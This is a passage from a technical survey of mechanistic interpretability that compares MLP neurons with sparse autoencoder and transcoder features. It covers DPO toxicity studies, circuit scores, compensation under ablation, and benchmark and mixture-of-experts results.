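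The search for relevant neurons started with a linear classifier trained to recognise toxic comments from the final residual stream. The output vectors most similar to the classifier's direction mostly promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of these vectors (neuron 770 in layer 19) at the final layer reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO reduced it to 0.208.

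DPO barely changed these output vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99 before and after training. The neurons' activations fell because many small changes in earlier layers moved the residual stream away from their input directions. The model therefore kept the ability to produce toxic text, and the researchers could reactivate it. A token list computed from the weights would look nearly identical before and after training, although the model behaves very differently.

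Lee and colleagues' account suggests that DPO works mainly by making the toxic neurons less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this by patching activations between models. In an untreated model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations from the DPO-trained version. They did the same with all the neurons whose contribution to the toxicity direction fell after DPO, a little over half of all MLP neurons.

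| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Larger set patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The larger set reproduces most of the effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeds it in GPT-2 and Mistral, partly because it leaves out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity rose after DPO. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from small shifts spread over the rest of the MLP layers, though Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic neurons become less active and that their output vectors can change the text.

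### Scoring a set of neurons

To explain a behaviour, we usually need a set of components, often called a circuit. Two scores show how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for instance by the lead of the correct verb. We measure it in the intact model ($M$), with every component under study ablated ($\varnothing$), with only the circuit left intact ($C$), and with only the circuit ablated ($\overline C$). Then

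$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower score is better. Faithfulness here measures only how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces, unlike mechanistic faithfulness, which concerns the steps of the computation.

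Suppose the intact model has a lead of 4 and ablating everything reduces it to 0. The table shows three possible circuits.

| Situation | Lead with only the circuit intact | Lead with only the circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effects add up | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A backup exists outside the circuit | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons outside the circuit oppose the answer | 6 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

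If all effects add up, the two scores always sum to 1, and completeness adds nothing to faithfulness. Completeness is useful when the sum differs from 1. In the second row, the circuit has perfect faithfulness, but the model can do without it. The third row shows how faithfulness can exceed 1, which *Sparse Transformer* also notes. Because the scores use averages over many prompts, faithfulness can also be 1 when the circuit overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

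### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used these scores to study subject-verb agreement. Their prompts followed four templates, from "The parents" (are) to "The athlete that the managers" (like). Each prompt had a partner with the subject's number changed. They chose neurons using 300 pairs per template and tested them on 40 others while mean-ablating everything outside the circuit.

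Ablating every neuron separately would take far too long, so they ranked the neurons with the gradient score described earlier. When a prompt $x$ has a partner $x'$, the score uses the difference between the two activations:

$$\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

In our example with "are" and "is", the derivative is 1 and the score on the plural prompt is 5 − 3 = 2. The lead falls by exactly this amount when we swap the activations. The earlier version, which uses $a_i(x)$ alone, gives 5, the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

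The researchers linearise the model for this calculation by freezing the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in Swish at their values on the prompt. The two branches of a gated neuron still multiply each other, so the calculation would count the neuron's activation twice. For a gate input of 2 and a linear input of 3, the activation is 5.28, and multiplying each input by its derivative gives 5.28 for each branch, or 10.56 in total. Halving the gradient at this step corrects the total to 5.28.

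The circuits of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which count a neuron separately at each token position, had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The hundredfold difference in size between circuits of hidden activations and circuits of output coordinates was measured with integrated gradients, an older method that averages the derivative over several steps between two activation values. The scores of hidden activations had more extreme outliers, so a few activations could account for more of the behaviour. The most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

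Hidden activations also had the advantage in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama when the researchers used zero ablation or chose neurons without partner prompts. With the linearised gradient, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features, so learned features may not be necessary.

Some of the neurons have recognisable roles. At the subject of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun, neuron 10537 in layer 29 is active before forms of "be". But a list of 200 neurons doesn't show how they work together. When the researchers also removed connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness, and a person can't follow nearly that many.

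### From Dallas to Austin

For their question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same researchers first kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons, from which they chose the 23 by hand. The 23 neurons were in six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

For the five groups that changed the top answer, the changes matched the labels. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. This is stronger evidence than the descriptions alone, because there would be no reason to expect that change if the description were wrong.

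But the researchers chose a separate factor between −4 and 4 for each group, and a factor of −4 reverses a neuron's contribution and quadruples it. Changing some unrelated neurons this much might also change the answer. A stricter test would try the same range of factors on random groups of similarly active neurons. The six groups also leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, so the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin may be only part of how the model finds the answer.

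A test of a single neuron avoids some of these problems because it does not need reversed or extremely large activations. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about different states. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a similar role across many questions.

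For addition problems, the researchers partly replaced hand selection with a systematic search. They looked for neurons whose scores distinguished sums ending in a particular digit from other sums, and found at least one good match for each of the ten digits. As a control, they searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, no neuron did much better than chance, so the digit matches are unlikely to be an accident of searching many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead had a language model select neurons related to distress from a larger candidate set, which saves work but still favours neurons that look relevant.

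### When later components compensate

Ablating a component can have little effect even when the component directly contributes a lot. In the earlier example, a later layer cancels 90% of neuron 1's contribution. Removing neuron 1 also removes the cancellation, so the lead of "cat" over "the" falls by only 0.4. This is the neuron's total effect, and its direct contribution is larger.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate, and that late MLP layers tend to reduce the score of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation on varied text when a single attention head was removed. This compensation was imperfect and noisy, and part of it came from a few MLP neurons that erase what earlier components have added.

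It may seem that the model notices the damage and repairs it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already working against the signal before the ablation. To test this, they weakened the signal gradually. If a neuron has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, setting it to $v$ gives a "dose" of

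$$\lambda=\frac{2(\bar a-v)}{a'-a},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

The normal activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's activation −1. In our example, where the activation is 5 on the plural prompt and 3 on the singular prompt, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4 on the plural prompt, far beyond the −1 that corresponds to a singular subject. On the singular prompt the dose is +4, so zeroing the neuron makes the singular signal four times as strong instead of removing it.

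Mean ablation can go wrong too. It sets a neuron to its average activation over a dataset, which is a typical value for the neuron but may be a large change compared with the small difference between two prompts. For example, if the neuron's activations on the prompts are 4.6 and 4.4 and its average is 4, mean ablation lowers the first activation by 0.6, three times the difference between the two activations.

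Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the correct answer's lead. The researchers changed the dose to these neurons and measured how later components affected the answer. Within the normal range, from −1 to 1, each component's contribution roughly followed a straight line:

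$$E(\lambda)=c+\gamma\lambda$$

For example, if $c=0$ and $\gamma=-2$, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and +2 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, but someone who looked only at the reversed case would think it had switched on to help.

The researchers fitted a line to each later component's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they opposed the signal, and positive for the other 16. The researchers then used the lines to predict the contributions at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of a component's range. Beyond −1, the contributions levelled off, so an ablation that pushes a neuron well outside its normal range can misrepresent how later components usually respond.

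This explanation is simpler than assuming a dedicated repair process, but the main evidence comes from one true-or-false task. The researchers also chose the 81 components because the components' token lists contained words related to truth or falsehood, so the ratio of opposing to supporting components may not be typical. Seven of ten attention heads in an earlier GPT-2 circuit followed the same kind of line, and all seven opposed the signal.

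To separate a neuron's own effect from compensation by later components, we can ablate the neuron while holding those components at their normal activations, then repeat the test and let them change. Testing several activation strengths within the neuron's normal range also shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at extreme values.

### Beyond the template

A circuit chosen using one kind of sentence may depend on details of those sentences. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined this for verb agreement in Pythia 1B in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head using phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They chose some of the neurons by gradient score and others by hand, and removed three that made little difference.

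They scored the circuit for necessity and sufficiency. Let $G$ be the model's preference for "is" over "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and $G'$ the same preference after "The keys to the cabinet". Then

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{average}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G-G'}$$

Here $G_{\text{average}}$ is the preference after setting the circuit to its average activations, and $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the preference after giving it the activations from the plural prompt. If ablating everything leaves no preference, necessity equals 1 minus completeness. Sufficiency differs from faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps working normally.

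On the original kind of sentence, $G$ was 3.48 and $G'$ was −3.48. Mean ablation reduced the preference to 0.76, a necessity of 78%, and swapping changed it to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. The researchers then tested the circuit on other sentences.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original type, with a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
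| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Examples from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The results on Wikipedia text are encouraging because Yao and colleagues did not use that text to choose the circuit. However, the circuit failed when they added an adverb to the templates, and activations from the simplest sentences did not transfer well to other sentence types. They also do not consider the circuit complete, since another attention head and neurons at the preposition carry some of the same information.

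A circuit found at one stage of training may not describe the same model at another stage. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 1B chose the right verb for both sentences in 99% of pairs, and two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many neurons that had worked with one of the earlier heads now worked with the new one.

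## Choosing between neurons and learned features

The tests in the previous section work on both neurons and learned features, so researchers still have to choose between them. For several years, most preferred learned features because neurons are often polysemantic. Direct comparisons have since made the choice less obvious.

### The case for each

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to both descriptions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen MLP neurons. But the features came from the residual stream, so the comparison varied both the decomposition method and the activations being decomposed.

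Paulo and colleagues tested each automated description on ten passages from every tenth of the component's activation range and on 100 passages where the component was inactive. Descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons, even when a neuron counted as active only if it was among the most active on that token. In a later study of skip transcoders, they found that descriptions of transcoder features stayed accurate at weaker activations than descriptions of SAE features did. Learned features also usually reproduce more of the layer's output than neurons do with the same number of active components.

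Ye and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue for neurons. Splitting the output by neuron is exact and requires no extra training, whereas a second network takes time to train and may produce features that the model doesn't have. If neurons and learned features are about equally easy to interpret, we should prefer neurons because they are already in the model.

Neurons also stay the same each time we analyze a given model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a vector rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. However, neurons are stable only because the model's weights are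 fixed. Retraining the model from different starting weights would probably change its neurons too, so their stability doesn't show that they are natural units of meaning.

### Neurons on the SAE benchmarks

Ye and colleagues evaluated neurons on SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M. They compared the neurons with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, with transcoders. The table gives eight measures for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The fourth column includes only the ten most active neurons on each token. The last column is for a model with random weights.

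| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of components ever active | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Classifying text from a few components | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
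| Editing a fact: other facts unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | not given |
| Editing a fact: target fact changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | not given |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between test settings, and the other models gave similar results. Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have only a limited advantage.

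The random model's scores suggest a less favourable reading, in which some of these tests barely distinguish good components from bad ones. On classification, the ten neurons score below the random model, both here and in Llama. The neurons' near-zero absorption is also hard to interpret, because the random model shows almost none either, presumably because it has no clean "starts with L" feature to absorb. In the description test, by the paper's account, a judge sees 14 passages, two of them active. A judge who always answered "inactive" would score 12/14, or 0.86, which is better than any score in the table. Comparing scores with the random model's is more useful for this test. The ten neurons' score is 84% of the way from the random model's to the transcoder's, while the score for all the neurons together is only 28% of the way.

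The two rows on editing facts need to be read together, because an edit that does nothing leaves every other fact unchanged. The SAE's 0.985 therefore means little, since its edits changed the target fact only 0.2% of the time. None of the methods succeeded at editing facts. Learned features have their clearest lead on the misleading cue test, but Ye and colleagues found that this score varied widely with the number of components removed, and Chanin found other faults in the test through the checks described earlier.

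The explained variance figures aren't directly comparable, because the SAE and the transcoder had roughly 90 to 100 active features per token, versus ten neurons.

One of the researchers also judged 50 components of each kind by hand, reading the ten passages that activated each component most strongly without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten version, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. The transcoder's lead came mostly from simple patterns, such as a single word. For broader concepts, the counts were 8, 9, 9 and 11, in the same order. With one judge and samples of 50, only the transcoder's overall lead is large enough to take seriously.

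In a second task, the judge tried to guess which method had produced each component. It correctly identified 86% of the ordinary neurons, which were recognizable from the size and spread of their activations. For the other three kinds, its accuracy was between 13% and 28%, roughly chance.

Neurons and transcoders get similar scores, but most transcoder features don't closely match any single neuron. Ye and colleagues matched each transcoder feature with the neuron whose output vector was most similar. Only 3% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a neuron, and 66% had no neuron above 0.3. Some of the unmatched features still represented recognisable concepts. The transcoder may have separated concepts that neurons mix together, or introduced new ones.

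### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski came to a different view of the overlap by measuring how often the matching features are active. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input direction and output vector both match those of one neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. For gated neurons, they use the positive and negative components described earlier. Ye and colleagues looked for the highest cosine similarity without reversing any signs, so they would have missed a feature that copies a neuron's negative side.

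Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. A random direction's best match among the 20,480 signed neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The next table shows six of them. The first two columns of figures are for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

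| Model | Share of features that match a neuron | Share of activity | Share of activity, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Neuron-matching features are a minority, but they often account for half or more of the activity in late layers because they are active over ten times as often as other features on average. Their share depends considerably on the threshold and the layers chosen. Under the stricter threshold, it was above 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders.

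The matching features also tend to be active on the same tokens as their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with the AUC, here the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature is active than on one where it isn't. They tested 301 pairs from Gemma 3 4B with similar output vectors, whether or not the input directions matched. The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs they could score fell below 0.7. When the input directions also matched closely, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was active.

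A typical feature that matches a neuron is active only about a third as often as that neuron ranks among the 32 most active in the layer. The feature therefore seems to copy the neuron's strongest activations and omit many of the weaker ones.

### Evidence about the other features

If half of a transcoder's activity repeats what the neurons already show, its value depends on the other half. Shabalin and Piotrowski give three reasons to doubt the value of that other half.

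The first comes from the Jacobian, which earlier served as a training target for transcoders. Here it serves as a measurement, the cosine similarity between the layer's Jacobian $J$ and the transcoder's $\hat J$:

$$\cos(J,\hat J)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}\hat J_{ij}}{\lVert J\rVert_F\,\lVert\hat J\rVert_F}$$

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The features that matched neurons scored about the same on their own, while the rest scored only 0.05. The squared cosine is the share of the layer's Jacobian that rescaling the transcoder's could reproduce, so 0.3 corresponds to about 9% and 0.05 to 0.25%. In late layers, the same number of neurons did as well as the whole transcoder or better, without any training.

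This result favours neurons partly because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of the terms. As Olah argued, a genuine feature spread over several neurons would match less well, and perhaps should. Even so, all the remaining features together score only 0.05, which is low enough to need an explanation.

The second reason concerns retraining. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their starting weights, again on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and counted how many features had a close match in the other run.

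| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only doubled the number of repeatable features, and about half or more of the repeatable features matched neurons. SAEs trained on the same layer's output behaved similarly. Under a slightly looser definition, 83% of the SAEs' neuron-matching features reappeared in a second run, compared with 1.2% of their other features.

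The pattern was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, the type that Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared in the second run, but only about 13,000 features in total matched a neuron, so at least 80% of the repeatable features were unlike any single neuron. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that only neuron-matching features correspond stably to something in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features among their limitations and haven't studied what they represent. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU ones, so the instability may have more to do with TopK than with learned features in general.

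The third reason is that many features in the TopK transcoders hardly moved during training. For features that didn't match neurons, the median cosine similarity between the input direction and its random starting direction was 0.48, while features that did match neurons had turned almost completely away from their starting directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that were ever active turned a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron. The TopK transcoders were also trained on only about half a billion tokens, compared with the 8 billion Paulo and colleagues used for their skip transcoders. Longer training might move more of the features.

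Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized each feature's input direction to a neuron's, with a little noise. After training, 92% of the features still had an input direction with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization. The transcoder initialized from neurons reached the same training loss sooner and had fewer features that were never active. In a version with 32 active features, its FVU was slightly worse than with random initialization (0.209 against 0.195), but its KL divergence was slightly better (1.16 against 1.29). Two very different sets of input directions can therefore give about equally good results.

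### Replacing the layer with its strongest neurons

In every model Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, a truncated sum of neurons corrected by a trained linear map beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU. Adding a linear path from the layer's input, and then an extra trained term for each neuron, lowered the FVU further but left the KL divergence about the same.

However, the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the linear map was trained to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU, while most of the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the layer's output. In the earlier comparison with parameter decomposition, transcoders were no longer consistently worse when they were also trained on the model's predictions, and the same might happen here.

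The replacement score measures how much of an answer we can trace back to the input. With 10 to 100 active components per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not.

### Adding numbers

Feucht and others traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose output vectors lie mostly in a 16-dimensional subspace. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 features that write to the same subspace.

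| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 features with output vectors close to a neuron's | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

The 63 features are active on much the same pairs of numbers as their neurons, so the transcoder seems to have recovered most of a known mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, but their own figures don't fit this well. Removing the 63 features lowers performance by 19 percentage points, and removing all 87 lowers it by 64. The 24 features make little difference unless the other 63 are removed. They could be a partial backup, or the model may cope with a moderate loss in this space but not a large one. Either way, an analysis that discarded them would miss a large part of the effect.

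A similar caution applies to features that track a character's position in a line of text, which help a model decide when to start a new line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest such features followed the activations of a single neuron. Under a looser definition, only 27 of the 142 such features across all layers matched a neuron.

### The colour red

In the other case, the transcoder added something. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and looked at the neurons in layer 22 that were active on that word:

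- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "display" and "visible".
- Neuron 7405 responds to the names of various colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

None of them represents red specifically. One of their TopK transcoders had two features whose strongest activations were only on the token "red". The output vector of one of these features is roughly a combination of four neurons' output vectors:

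$$d\approx0.68\,v_{5039}+0.38\,v_{7405}+0.15\,v_{10100}+0.09\,v_{4137}$$

The combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. When neuron 5039 activates, the text could be about something red or something transparent, and the colour neuron's activation distinguishes the two. We would expect this under the superposition hypothesis, in which several polysemantic neurons jointly represent one clear concept.

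The Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer didn't separate the meanings. On the same prompt, its relevant features were copies of the three neurons, including one with the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". Whether a transcoder separates a polysemantic neuron's meanings therefore depends on how it was trained, and the evidence that one can do so here comes from one word in one layer.

### Where learned features do better

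Polysemanticity shows up mostly in a neuron's weaker activations. In the sorting test described earlier, neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the top of the activation range. With passages from the whole range, the neurons did noticeably worse. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' results on descriptions. It also explains why Ye and colleagues found so little difference, since keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token removes most of the activations that are hard to describe.

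Learned features have a larger advantage on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched the first six layers of several models for the component that best detected each phrase. The test texts without the phrase contained only one of its two words, so a component couldn't succeed by recognising either word alone. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated the chosen component contained the phrase.

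| Model | Neurons | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

Classifiers built on Gemma's neurons could still distinguish the phrases from the near misses, with an average AUC of 0.988. The neurons contain the information, but the neuron that carries it is much more active on something else. The same problem affects tests that classify text from one or a few components. In all eight models Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, neurons beat transcoders on average across 113 such tasks, but a high score doesn't mean that the neuron represents the concept.

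The type of transcoder also matters. The Qwen transcoder in the table used Matryoshka training. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model detected the phrases equally well but passed the check on its top text for only 2.6% of the phrases.

The two approaches differ most in early layers. In the first third of the model, neuron-matching features made up at most a third of the features in the attribution graphs that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced, and often much less. In the last third, they made up at least 40% for all but one transcoder. One possible reason is that early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them would not give sparse features. The low overlap alone doesn't show that the learned features are right, since they could be artefacts of training.

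### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of this evidence comes from dense models, which use the whole MLP layer on every token. Many of the largest models now use a mixture of experts instead. The layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token and gives each a weight $g_e$. The layer's output still splits exactly by neuron:

$$y=\sum_e g_e\sum_i a_{e,i}\,v_{e,i}$$

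Experts that the router doesn't pick have a weight of zero, so only 7,744 of the 92,224 neurons in a layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B can contribute on a given token. Of these, 2,112 belong to a shared expert that processes every token.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts from one or more neurons in 12 models. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using a single neuron often did nearly as well as those using many, while in dense models they did much worse. The gap was larger for models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Single-neuron classifiers did better on OLMoE than on the dense OLMo 7B, although OLMoE uses a seventh as many parameters per token.

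The test was easier for the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens sent to it by the router, which had already partly sorted them. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and a model with thousands of experts has more chances of producing a good result by luck. As an alternative, they describe whole experts, which they found to have fairly specific jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

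Early results from Shabalin and Piotrowski also suggest that transcoders add less here. Neurons in the experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B passed the two-word phrase check for 20.1% of the phrases, almost as many as the best Qwen transcoder. A transcoder with 262,144 features is only about twice as wide as a layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which has 131,584 neurons. When they trained one on such a layer, it represented only a quarter of the neurons. Width alone may not explain this, since in a separate experiment they trained an MLP to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B, and it recovered only 73% of the original neurons despite having the same size and design.

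Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at a few examples and still found polysemantic neurons in these models. They also found that the shared expert often influenced the answer more than all the chosen experts combined, so describing one expert could leave out most of what the layer does.

### Which to use

For a dense model, the choice depends mainly on the question.

| Purpose | Start with | State of the evidence |
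|---|---|---|
| Account for all of a layer's output on one token | Neurons | Certain, since the sum is exact |
| Find what drives a behaviour in middle or late layers | Neurons, with positive and negative activations separate | Good for a few tasks, such as verb agreement and addition |
| Trace an answer back to the input with few components | Transcoder for each layer | Mixed, and depends on the transcoder |
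| Find a narrow concept or phrase, especially in early layers | Wide transcoder | Strong in Gemma 3 4B, weaker in Qwen 3 4B |
| Describe a component over its whole activation range | Transcoder | Fairly consistent, but almost all from automated tests |
| Change the model's weights | Neurons | Thin |

The second row is based largely on the circuits that Arora and colleagues found. For the last row, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 41 neurons related to distress in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and multiplied their output vectors by −4. This edit is simple because each neuron's output vector is a column of the weight matrix. On puzzles with no solution, the share of conversations in which the model sounded clearly frustrated fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general tests stayed the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that the edit could also hide a useful sign of a model's internal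 state.

For middle and late layers, it makes sense to start with around 64 neurons per token, which requires no training, and to add a transcoder if the neurons' descriptions are too mixed to be useful. For early layers, it is better to start with a transcoder, but confirming any important feature requires intervening in the original model. Cross-layer transcoders need particular care because there is evidence that they skip steps in the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski added to this evidence when they examined two of them and found that the features least like neurons tended to write most heavily to later layers.

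We can compare a transcoder's features with the MLP's neurons using two matrix multiplications, one for the input directions and one for the output vectors. If a feature matches a neuron, we can use the neuron in the explanation instead and test it directly. If it matches no neuron, we can look for the feature in a second transcoder trained from a different initialization. A feature that fails both checks may still be real, but its label alone is weak evidence that the model uses it.

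Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron in the layer. A transcoder for a layer of Gemma 3 4B would therefore need at least 40,960 features, which most public transcoders exceed. One for a layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B would need more than 526,000, so they recommend using neurons for mixture-of-experts models. They base this recommendation on transcoders for a single layer of one such model. Their main results come from base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text, so it is less certain that the results apply to chat models and other languages.
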